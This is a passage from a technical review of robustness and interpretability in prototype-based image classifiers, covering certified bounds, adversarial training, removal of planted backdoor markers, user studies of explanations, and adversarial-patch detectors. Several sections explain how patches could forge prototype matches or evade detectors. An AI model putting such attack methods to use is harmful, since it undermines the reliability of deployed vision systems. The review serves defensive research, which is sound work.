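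The earlier results by Khalid and Paaßen deserve more doubt. They set L to 1, tested only one-step attacks, and found that the constrained prototype classifier was the most robust on all three datasets. But in the later study, ordinary training already kept the stretch on noisy pairs below about 0.7, so a limit of 1 should hardly have affected the encoder. Khan and colleagues warn that in preliminary runs with L = 1 they had mistakenly let the attack optimise the penalty as well, which made the model look much more robust than it was. They don't say whether those were the published runs.

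In 2022, Voráček and Hein replaced pixel distance with a perceptual metric, which is computed from a network's features and meant to match human judgement. Khan and colleagues report that this method reached 80.3 per cent clean accuracy and 40.5 per cent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The certificate covers changes that are small by the perceptual metric, so it gives little information about how many pixels an attacker may alter.

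### Adding up parts, present and absent

ProtoPNet adds up evidence from many prototypes instead of picking the closest one, so the simple margin doesn't apply to it, even in feature space. In *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations*, Saralajew, Rana and colleagues (2024) prove a bound for a classifier that also adds up evidence and can count the absence of a part in favour of a class.

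Their model turns the distance between the input and each prototype into a detection value,

detection = exp(−distance / σ),

which is 1 for a perfect match and fades towards 0. The constant σ sets how quickly it fades. Each class distributes a total weight of 1 over statements of the form "this prototype is present" and "this prototype is absent". A presence statement contributes its weight times the detection, and an absence statement its weight times 1 minus the detection.

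For example, a sparrow's beak might match the sparrow-beak prototype at 0.8 and the cardinal-beak prototype at 0.1. Each class score gives a weight of 0.5 to the presence of that class's beak and 0.5 to the absence of the other. The sparrow class then scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85, and the cardinal class scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15.

For the proof, one sorts the detections by which class they help. Let C be the weighted sum of detections that help the right class, either because it wants the part present or because the rival wants it absent. Let O be the same sum for detections that help the rival. Let B be the right class's total weight on absence minus the rival's. The lead is then C − O + B. By the triangle inequality, a change of size t can shrink a detection at most by the factor exp(−t/σ) and raise it at most by exp(t/σ), so the lead is still at least

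C exp(−t/σ) − O exp(t/σ) + B.

This falls steadily as t grows and reaches zero at

t = σ ln[(B + √(B² + 4CO)) / (2O)].

No change smaller than t can make that rival win. The guarantee for the image is the smallest t over all rivals, computed with the smallest σ of any prototype. For the sparrow, C = 0.8, O = 0.1 and B = 0, so t = 1.04σ.

The theorem assumes that the image is classified correctly, that the distance comes from a norm (as Euclidean distance does), and that there is no encoder. With an encoder, the bound holds only in feature space. Saralajew and colleagues also prove looser versions for squared distances and for tangent distance, which is the distance from an image to a flat surface of variants of a prototype, such as slightly rotated copies.

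They tested models with 20 prototypes on MNIST, each a whole digit, against changes of Euclidean size 1:

| Model | Distance | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype | Plain | 79.5% | 58.8% | 32.4% |
| Presence and absence, trained for the bound | Plain | 83.7% | 61.3% | 35.0% |
| Nearest prototype | Squared | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| Presence and absence, trained for the bound | Squared | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
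| Presence and absence, ordinary training | Squared | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| Nearest prototype | Tangent | 92.9% | 79.7% | 63.2% |
| Presence and absence, trained for the bound | Tangent | 89.8% | 73.7% | 29.3% |

With plain distances, the new model slightly beats the nearest-prototype classifier on every measure. With the other two, its certified accuracy is about half as high or less, which Saralajew and colleagues attribute to applying the triangle inequality repeatedly. The bound can be very loose. The model in the fifth row has almost no certified accuracy, yet it withstood the attacks better than any other model in the table that compares digits with single prototypes.

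Counting a part's absence as evidence does not protect against a forged part. If a sticker raises the cardinal-beak detection from 0.1 to 1, the sparrow class drops to 0.4 and the cardinal class rises to 0.6. With presence alone, sparrow would score 0.8 and cardinal 1, so the cardinal class scores higher either way. Under max pooling, a red beak counts as absent only if no region of the picture matches it.

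Using absent parts as evidence does improve accuracy. Saralajew and colleagues put their final layer on a PIP-Net encoder and reached 87.8 per cent on the 200 bird species, compared with 84.3 per cent for PIP-Net itself. When they allowed only presence statements, accuracy fell to 28.6 per cent. They report no attacks on these bird models, and the theorem does not give the models a guarantee in terms of pixels.

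### Max pooling and small changes

One of the digit models is much more like ProtoPNet. Its prototypes are 7-by-7-pixel patches. It compares each one with the image at many positions and keeps the best match. Saralajew and colleagues show how this model distinguishes two ways of writing a seven, but give no robustness figures for it.

The theorem still extends easily to a classifier that uses the best-matching patch. A change of size t to the whole image changes each patch by at most t, so no patch's distance to a prototype can shift by more than the proof already allows. The smallest of these distances can't shift by more than that either, so using the best match doesn't weaken the guarantee from this kind of proof.

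ProtoPNet's similarity formula is more of a problem than its pooling. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity can change by up to 100 times the change in distance when a match is nearly perfect, and by about 6 times at a distance of 0.3. Suppose a species leads its rival by 5, each has ten prototypes with a weight of 1, and all distances stay above 0.3. In the worst case, all twenty similarities move the wrong way at once, so the species is sure to keep its lead only if each shifts by less than 0.25, which corresponds to a change of about 0.04 in feature distance. Dividing that distance by the L of a deep, unconstrained encoder is unlikely to leave a useful guarantee.

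### How many matches guarantee a prediction

A different kind of proof takes the computed similarities as given and identifies which of them are enough to determine the prediction. Soria and colleagues call the result an abductive latent explanation. It is "abductive" because the listed facts are sufficient for the prediction, and "latent" because they concern the network's features rather than the input's pixels.

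ProtoPNet's usual explanation lists the few strongest matches, so every other prototype scores no higher than the last one listed. To check whether the list guarantees the prediction, one gives the unlisted prototypes the scores in that range that most favour a rival class. If the predicted class still beats every rival, the prediction is guaranteed. Otherwise, one adds the next strongest match and checks again.

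In their penguin example, the royal penguin's beak scores 8 and the next strongest match, the emperor's neck patch, scores 3. The beak alone isn't sufficient to guarantee the royal penguin prediction, because the emperor's parts could also score up to 8, and the emperor would then win by 216 to 120. Adding the neck patch to the list, even though it is evidence for the wrong species, limits every unlisted match to a score of at most 3. The royal penguin then wins by 95 to 81 even in the worst case, so the two matches are sufficient.

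A standard ProtoPNet explanation shows about ten prototypes, but for networks trained on bird photographs, Soria and colleagues needed 239 on average, out of 2,000. Cars took 25 and handwritten digits 9. In *Beyond L2*, Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026) extended the method to other designs and trained new networks. On birds, ProtoPNet needed 314 matches, ProtoPool 67, TesNet 58 and PIP-Net 18. PIP-Net needs fewer because its weights are sparse and never negative, but 18 is still several times the roughly four parts it typically finds for the predicted species.

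So the ten matches shown to a user usually don't determine the answer, and the user can't rule out that the unlisted prototypes would change it. But the count is pessimistic because it allows hundreds of unlisted prototypes to take their worst values together, and a real encoder may never produce that combination.

These explanations cover max pooling, and the 2026 version also covers ProtoPool's maximum minus mean. The existential rule makes some of them long, because one cell is enough to prove that a part scores at least 5, but proving that it scores no more than 5 takes information about all 49 cells. In a second version of the method, Soria and colleagues list pairs of a cell and a prototype. These explanations averaged 671 pairs for correctly classified birds but needed all 98,000 for misclassified ones.

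Soria and colleagues suggest that a long explanation could signal an unreliable prediction. On cars, correct predictions needed 12 matches and wrong ones needed 141. An attacker could probably evade this check by increasing the false class's lead, since a larger lead needs fewer matches to secure.

The guarantee has a more basic gap as protection against manipulation, because it holds for any image with the listed similarities, and an attack changes those similarities. If a sticker raises the similarity score for the emperor's neck patch from 3 to 7, the explanation no longer applies to the altered image, though it is still true of the original. Covering attacks would require knowing how far a given change to the image can move each similarity, which again requires a limit on the encoder.

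### From small changes to patches

None of these theorems is stated for patches, and the Euclidean ones cover almost no patch in practice. A patch k pixels wide on a grey image can amount to a Euclidean change of size k, because each of its k² pixels can change by 1, so a certificate for size 1 covers a patch of one pixel. On a colour photograph, a patch 32 pixels wide can be a change of size 55. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the classification of CIFAR-10 images flipped at an average size of 0.194.

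For whole-image prototypes without an encoder, a direct calculation does much better. Each altered pixel changes the lead in squared distance, b² − a², by at most 2, whatever its new value. Suppose the right prototype is at distance a = 6 and the closest wrong one is at b = 7.48, so that this lead is about 20. The margin guarantee only covers changes up to a distance of 0.74, which is less than the change from turning one pixel from black to white. But the direct calculation shows that a sticker of 3 by 3 pixels can reduce the lead by at most 18, so it provably can't flip the answer.

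This works because the sticker doesn't change the evidence from pixels outside it. But when the prototypes are small parts and the model takes the best match for each, a sticker as large as a part can set that part's detection score to 1 wherever it is placed.

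## Trade-offs between robustness and interpretability in practice

A trade-off between robustness and interpretability would mean that improving one worsens the other. Many results that sound like this concern other properties. Training ProtoPNet on attacked photographs lowered its clean accuracy by about 20 points, and the early certified defences also lost a lot of accuracy. These findings show a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, but not that the explanations became harder to understand. Interpretable models are also supposed to keep a user's trust in line with the model's actual reliability, and an attacker benefits when the two don't match.

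A change can improve one of these relationships and damage another, so the most useful experiments are those in which researchers changed one property and measured the others.

### Adversarial training on bird sounds

In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) set out to make a prototype network more robust, then checked its accuracy and prototypes. Their network, AudioProtoPNet, applies ProtoPNet's design to sound. It turns five seconds of audio into a spectrogram, a picture of pitch against time, and compares the cells of an 8-by-19 grid with 20 prototypes per species. They compared it with a network that has the same type of encoder, a ConvNeXt, but an ordinary linear classifier instead of prototypes.

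Adversarial training alters each spectrogram with a one-step attack and penalizes differences between the network's predictions for the original and altered versions. The method also slightly perturbs the network's weights during training, so that training reaches a solution that doesn't depend on their exact values.

The researchers measured clean performance by average precision, which is 1 if the network ranks every recording that contains a species above every recording that doesn't. For robustness they used the score

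exp(1 − clean precision / precision under attack),

which is 1 if the attack has no effect. The score falls quickly. A value of 0.56 means that the network kept about 63 per cent of its precision, and 0.03 means that it kept about 22 per cent. The limits in the table are the largest change to any value in the standardised spectrogram.

| | ConvNeXt, ordinary training | ConvNeXt, adversarial | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary training | AudioProtoPNet, adversarial |
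|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean average precision | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Robustness, attack on the predicted species, limit 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Robustness, attack on the features, limit 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Robustness, attack on the features, limit 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Prototype stability, limit 0.1 | – | – | 0.27 | 0.65 |

Clean precision rose along with robustness, the opposite of what happened to ProtoPNet on bird photographs. The likely reason is that the networks were trained on mostly good-quality recordings of single birds, but were tested on finding the same species in continuous field recordings full of wind, traffic and other birds. Adversarial training may have helped them ignore some of that noise. AudioProtoPNet's precision rose from 0.25 to 0.32 in a noisy set from the Amazon basin, but did not rise in a set where it was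 already 0.68. Across the seven test sets, gains tended to be larger where the training and test recordings differed more (a rank correlation of 0.43), but seven points are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Accuracy and robustness don't always conflict, but the gain in robustness was limited. When the attack aimed at the predicted species and could change each value by 0.05 or more, every version of both networks scored below 0.01.

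The last row of the table is the most relevant to existential evidence. Here the attack picks one of the network's prototypes at random and tries to make at least one cell of the grid resemble it, which is what a forger needs under the one-match rule. The stability score combines two numbers, one for how well the network still classifies and one for how far the best-matching cell has moved towards the chosen prototype. Adversarial training raised the first from 0.18 to 0.52 and the second from 0.74 to 0.94. Most of the improvement in "prototype stability" is therefore an improvement in classification.

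The forgeries were poor even before adversarial training. Converted back into distances, 0.74 means that the attack closed only about 23 per cent of the gap between the best-matching cell and the prototype. After adversarial training it closed about 6 per cent. Forging a chosen part was evidently much harder than spoiling the classification. This is only mildly reassuring about the one-match rule, because a real attacker wouldn't choose a prototype at random. To make the network report a particular species, an attacker could try all 20 of that species' prototypes and keep whichever was easiest to imitate.

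The comparison with ConvNeXt is also evidence against the idea that prototypes make a network less robust. With ordinary training the two networks were about equally fragile, and after adversarial training the prototype network was more robust, especially against attacks on the features. However, the two networks' encoders were trained separately, and the attacks used only ten steps from a single starting point, so a stronger attack might narrow the gap.

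None of these measurements tests whether a person can understand the prototypes. A prototype that responds reliably to the hum of a particular microphone would count as stable. Heinrich and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

### Teaching a network about parts

*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing the other direction, whether making a network more interpretable also makes it more robust. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining the parts of objects, such as the handle and head of a hammer, in 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 100 for each of the thousand classes. The researchers then trained a second network on these outlines and used it to label the parts in the rest of the training images.

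They then trained a ResNet-50 to classify images while predicting the outlines of the parts from its features on three grids, the finest with 28 by 28 cells. The baseline had the same architecture and adversarial training, but without parts. The table gives accuracy on 10,000 test images. AutoAttack generated the small perturbations.

| | Without parts | With parts |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.1% | 67.8% |
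| Each pixel changed by up to 4/255 | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 8/255 | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| Limit on the Euclidean size of the change | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Limit on the sum of all changes | 5.0% | 6.2% |

Every figure improved, mostly by about a point. That is a small gain for 8,000 hours of work, although the annotations have other uses. Nakka and Salzmann got a larger improvement on bird species by pushing the features of different species apart, without any part labels.

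Even this small gain depended on how the network was built and trained, so learning to predict parts doesn't automatically make a network robust. Accuracy under the main attack was 36.9 per cent, below the baseline, when the network predicted parts only from its last and coarsest grid. It was the same when the network used all three grids but lacked the connections that pass information from the coarse grids to the finer ones. Training on the hand-drawn outlines alone, without the automatic labels for the other images, reduced accuracy to 33.0 per cent. Li and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted to the annotated images.

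The finished network is also no more interpretable than the baseline. The researchers remove the layers that predict parts after training, which leaves an ordinary ResNet-50 that outputs a class and no explanation. Li and colleagues also tested one design that keeps the parts in the decision by dividing the image into parts and then classifying the result. Its accuracy was 67.3 per cent without an attack and 38.7 per cent under the main attack, so it was about as robust as the baseline, with more than twice as many parameters. This result suggests that making a model base its decision on visible parts has little effect on its robustness to small perturbations. The study did not test adversarial patches, for which the way a model combines its parts should matter more.

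### Finding and removing a bad prototype

Supporters of interpretable models can accept all this and still argue that such models are safer in practice, because people can inspect them, find what an attacker exploits and remove it. There is good evidence that this works for markers that appear as prototypes.

The skin-lesion models by Nauta and colleagues had learned to treat coloured calibration patches as a sign that a lesion is benign. This is simple to fix in PIP-Net because each class score is a sum. Suppose a melanoma next to a patch scores 4 for "malignant" and 5 for "benign", with 2 of the 5 coming from the lesion and 3 from the patch. The model predicts "benign". If a doctor sets the weight of the patch prototype to zero, the "benign" score drops to 2 and the prediction becomes "malignant". Scores for images without that prototype don't change, and nobody has to retrain the model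 or mark the patches in thousands of photographs.

The models also have few enough prototypes to inspect. The skin model used 119 in total and about 14 in a typical image, while the ankle model used 29 in total and two to three in a typical image. Inspecting them also revealed an X-ray labelled "normal" that plainly showed metal hardware in the bone.

But disabling a prototype can also discard legitimate evidence. The ankle prototype for casts and splints, for example, also responded to soft tissue in a few images. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for splitting a PIP-Net prototype that mixes several features, such as a bird's throat and its head. The user sorts example patches into two groups, and the tool copies the prototype and trains each copy on one group, with the rest of the encoder frozen. A doctor could in principle use it to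 separate casts from soft tissue and disable only the prototype for casts.

These trade-offs assume that the model works, but a model can have readable prototypes and still be useless for most of its task. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) reports that PIP-Net, tested on 14 chest X-ray labels, gave meaningful predictions for only two of them, "no finding" and "support devices".

### Forbidding a prototype during training

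Switching off a prototype doesn't change the encoder, and further training could bring the same marker back. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a tool that tries to prevent this in ProtoPNet. A user looks at the training images that activate each prototype most and marks any that show something irrelevant. The tool cuts out the irrelevant region and adds its feature vector to a list of forbidden concepts. It then trains the network further, penalizing any prototype that resembles a forbidden concept, and the user inspects the result. Users can also mark good prototypes, which the network is rewarded for keeping.

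To test ProtoPDebug, the researchers took photographs of five bird species and pasted a coloured square into the training images of three of them, using a different colour for each. The squares resemble simple backdoor triggers. An ordinary ProtoPNet learned them and did badly on test photographs without squares. With one marked example of each square, ProtoPDebug restored the network's performance to that of one trained on clean photographs. A rival method that needs the relevant pixels marked in each image did not reach that level even with every training image marked.

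The test photographs contained no squares, so this result shows that the network learned to recognise the birds again. It doesn't measure the backdoor's success rate, which would require testing the network on birds of other species with a square pasted onto them.

Natural markers were harder to remove. When users rejected prototypes of branches and sky for five species with distinctive backgrounds, the network learned new shortcuts, for one species replacing tree branches with a chain. After two rounds of corrections no bad prototypes were left, and the average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, had risen from 0.56 to 0.62. The share of the prototypes' activation that fell on the bird rose from 68 to 88 per cent.

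On COVID-19 chest X-rays, human correction raised the F1 score from 0.26 to 0.54 when the test images came from different sources than the training images. The corrected model was still far from reliable, even though its remaining prototypes looked sensible.

Bontempelli and colleagues point out that a malicious annotator could abuse the same channel by forbidding good prototypes and approving bad ones. They recommend restricting the tool to trusted people.

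### Correction in minutes

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) made correcting a model fast enough for a live session. Its tool, Proto-RSet, keeps the encoder and prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet fixed and describes all the final layers that would perform almost equally well. When a user rejects a prototype, the tool picks one of those layers in which that prototype has a weight of zero. If there is none, it warns the user that the model would perform worse without the prototype.

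The researchers pasted coloured squares into the training images of 100 of the 200 bird species and trained a ProtoPNet on them. They then recruited 31 people online to remove every prototype that focused entirely on a square, which took the participants 34 minutes on average. The table shows each method's computing time and change in accuracy when it removed the prototypes the participants chose.

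| Method | Computing time | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Set the weights to zero | almost none | −6.4 points |
| Set the weights to zero, retrain the last layer | 8.4 minutes | −0.6 points |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 minutes | +0.8 points |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 minutes | −0.5 points |

ProtoPDebug's average hides large differences, with a standard deviation of 10.4 points, compared with 0.7 for Proto-RSet.

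People without training in machine learning can therefore find planted markers and remove them with almost no loss of accuracy, at least when the markers are bright squares that they have been told to look for. But the participants removed very different numbers of prototypes, with a mean of 81 and a standard deviation of 45. They were all looking at the same model, so some of them must have missed many bad prototypes or removed many good ones.

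The encoder also still responds to the squares after the correction. Proto-RSet guarantees that a rejected prototype has no weight, but a square could still change the features of a neighbouring cell, and with them the score of a prototype that appears unrelated to the squares. VGG-19, the encoder in this experiment, has receptive fields large enough for this to happen.

A second test, on skin lesions, shows how hard it can be to judge a suspicious prototype. Donnelly and colleagues found that ten of the 21 prototypes either ignored the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised accuracy slightly, from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. The tool gave a warning about the tenth, and when the researchers removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent. They treat this as a success for the warning, but we would also expect a large loss of accuracy if the prototype were a shortcut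 that works on the test images too. When the test set comes from the same source as the training data, a shortcut can raise test accuracy, so removing it can lower that accuracy even if it makes the model more reliable in a new hospital.

All these repairs depend on a user rejecting a prototype that looks wrong, but the disguised backdoors that Baniecki and Biecek planted in PIP-Net leave no such prototype.

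### How well people judge the explanations

Users who inspect single predictions face a harder task than those who look for coloured squares. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people do it in 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited on Amazon's platform for paid online tasks. The studies compared four kinds of explanation. Two came from the prototype models ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The others were BagNet's map of local evidence and GradCAM, a method applied after an ordinary network has made its prediction to highlight the regions that mattered to it.

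In one task, participants saw a bird photograph and the explanation for one prediction, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four different predictions and picked the correct one. The researchers hid the species names so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds. The last column of the table covers photographs that the model had classified correctly, and guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

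| Explanation | Correct predictions judged correct | Wrong predictions judged correct | Correct prediction picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. They accepted correct predictions more often, so the explanations carried some information. If a model were right 80 per cent of the time and its user accepted predictions at these rates, about 85 per cent of the accepted predictions would be right, but the user would also reject more than a quarter of the correct ones.

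ProtoPNet did better than the other three on wrong predictions, but participants varied so much that its lead over BagNet means little. In the four-way task, people did best with GradCAM, which explains a network that isn't interpretable by design. An architecture built for interpretability evidently doesn't guarantee that people can use its explanations.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the two image regions in each matched pair looked, and found no significant relationship between these ratings and ProtoPNet's similarity scores. This is weak support for the view of Hoffmann and colleagues that the encoder measures similarity differently from how people judge it, because the reported p-values imply that each test compared only about ten data points, too few to detect a moderate relationship.

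Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they would prefer a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as driving. People may therefore give up more accuracy to get explanations than they regain by using them to catch errors. An attacker could exploit this excess trust in explanations without weakening the model.

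*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities and for hiding the similarity scores, which a prototype network uses to reach its answer. Kim and colleagues had simplified the display because pilot studies suggested that the full explanation, with ten prototypes and their source images, scores and weights, was too complex. Both points seem fair, since the full display might help a trained user but a busy one might not read it.

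The participants were also not bird experts, and the errors were ordinary mistakes on unaltered photographs. A crude sticker attack might be easier to catch than these mistakes. But if the sticker works through the receptive field and the box stays on the bird's head, the user has to judge whether one head resembles another, which HIVE's participants found difficult.

### Prototypes that look for the attack

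A defender can also use a second model to detect patches. AdvPatchXAI, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, is a prototype model trained for this task. In such a detector, the prototypes represent signs of tampering instead of parts of birds, and one suspicious region is enough to justify an alarm.

In a bird classifier, the existential rule helps the attacker, who needs only one cell to match a beak. The same rule makes a detector that takes the maximum harder to evade, because the attacker has to keep every cell below the alarm threshold, including all the cells that the patch touches, while the patch still fools the classifier. Low scores in the clean part of the picture can't offset a high score, as they could if the detector averaged over its grid.

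The rule helps only if the detector recognises the patch, which for a new kind of patch depends on whether the encoder places it near the patches seen in training. An attacker who knows the detector can also search for a patch that changes the predicted class while lowering the detector's highest similarity. Some early patch defences failed against attackers who knew about them, so a high detection rate on ready-made patches is weak evidence that the detector will catch patches designed to evade it.

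Firing on any suspicious region causes false alarms, and a finer grid again makes them more likely. If errors in different cells were independent, a detector with a 7-by-7 grid could make at most one false match in about 4,900 cells to keep false alarms to 1 per cent of clean images. With PIP-Net's 26-by-26 grid, the limit would be one in about 67,000.

Even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate can be too high. If one image in 10,000 carries a patch and the detector catches every one, there will be about a hundred false alarms for each real attack. A laboratory that reads 300 scans a day would get about three false alarms daily, which someone could check, but a camera that analyses 30 frames a second would get about 18 a minute. People who see that many may stop taking them seriously, and an attacker can speed this up by putting up harmless stickers that set off the detector.

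False alarms do more damage when the defence acts on them automatically. Some defences locate the suspected patch and paint over it before the main model sees the image, so a mistake erases part of a genuine scene. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *False Positives Matter* that the usual evaluations overlook this damage, and that these defences make such mistakes because they ignore the meaning of the scene. Their method assesses whether a suspicious region belongs in the picture before removing it, and explains its decision. In their experiments, it reduced false alarms considerably and doubled the overall accuracy of locating patches.

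An explanation may be more useful here than in HIVE. A guard who gets an alarm with a box around part of the image only has to decide whether the box contains a sticker, which is probably much easier than deciding whether two birds' heads match. However, the guard sees only what the detector has flagged, so the explanation can help them catch false alarms but not missed stickers.
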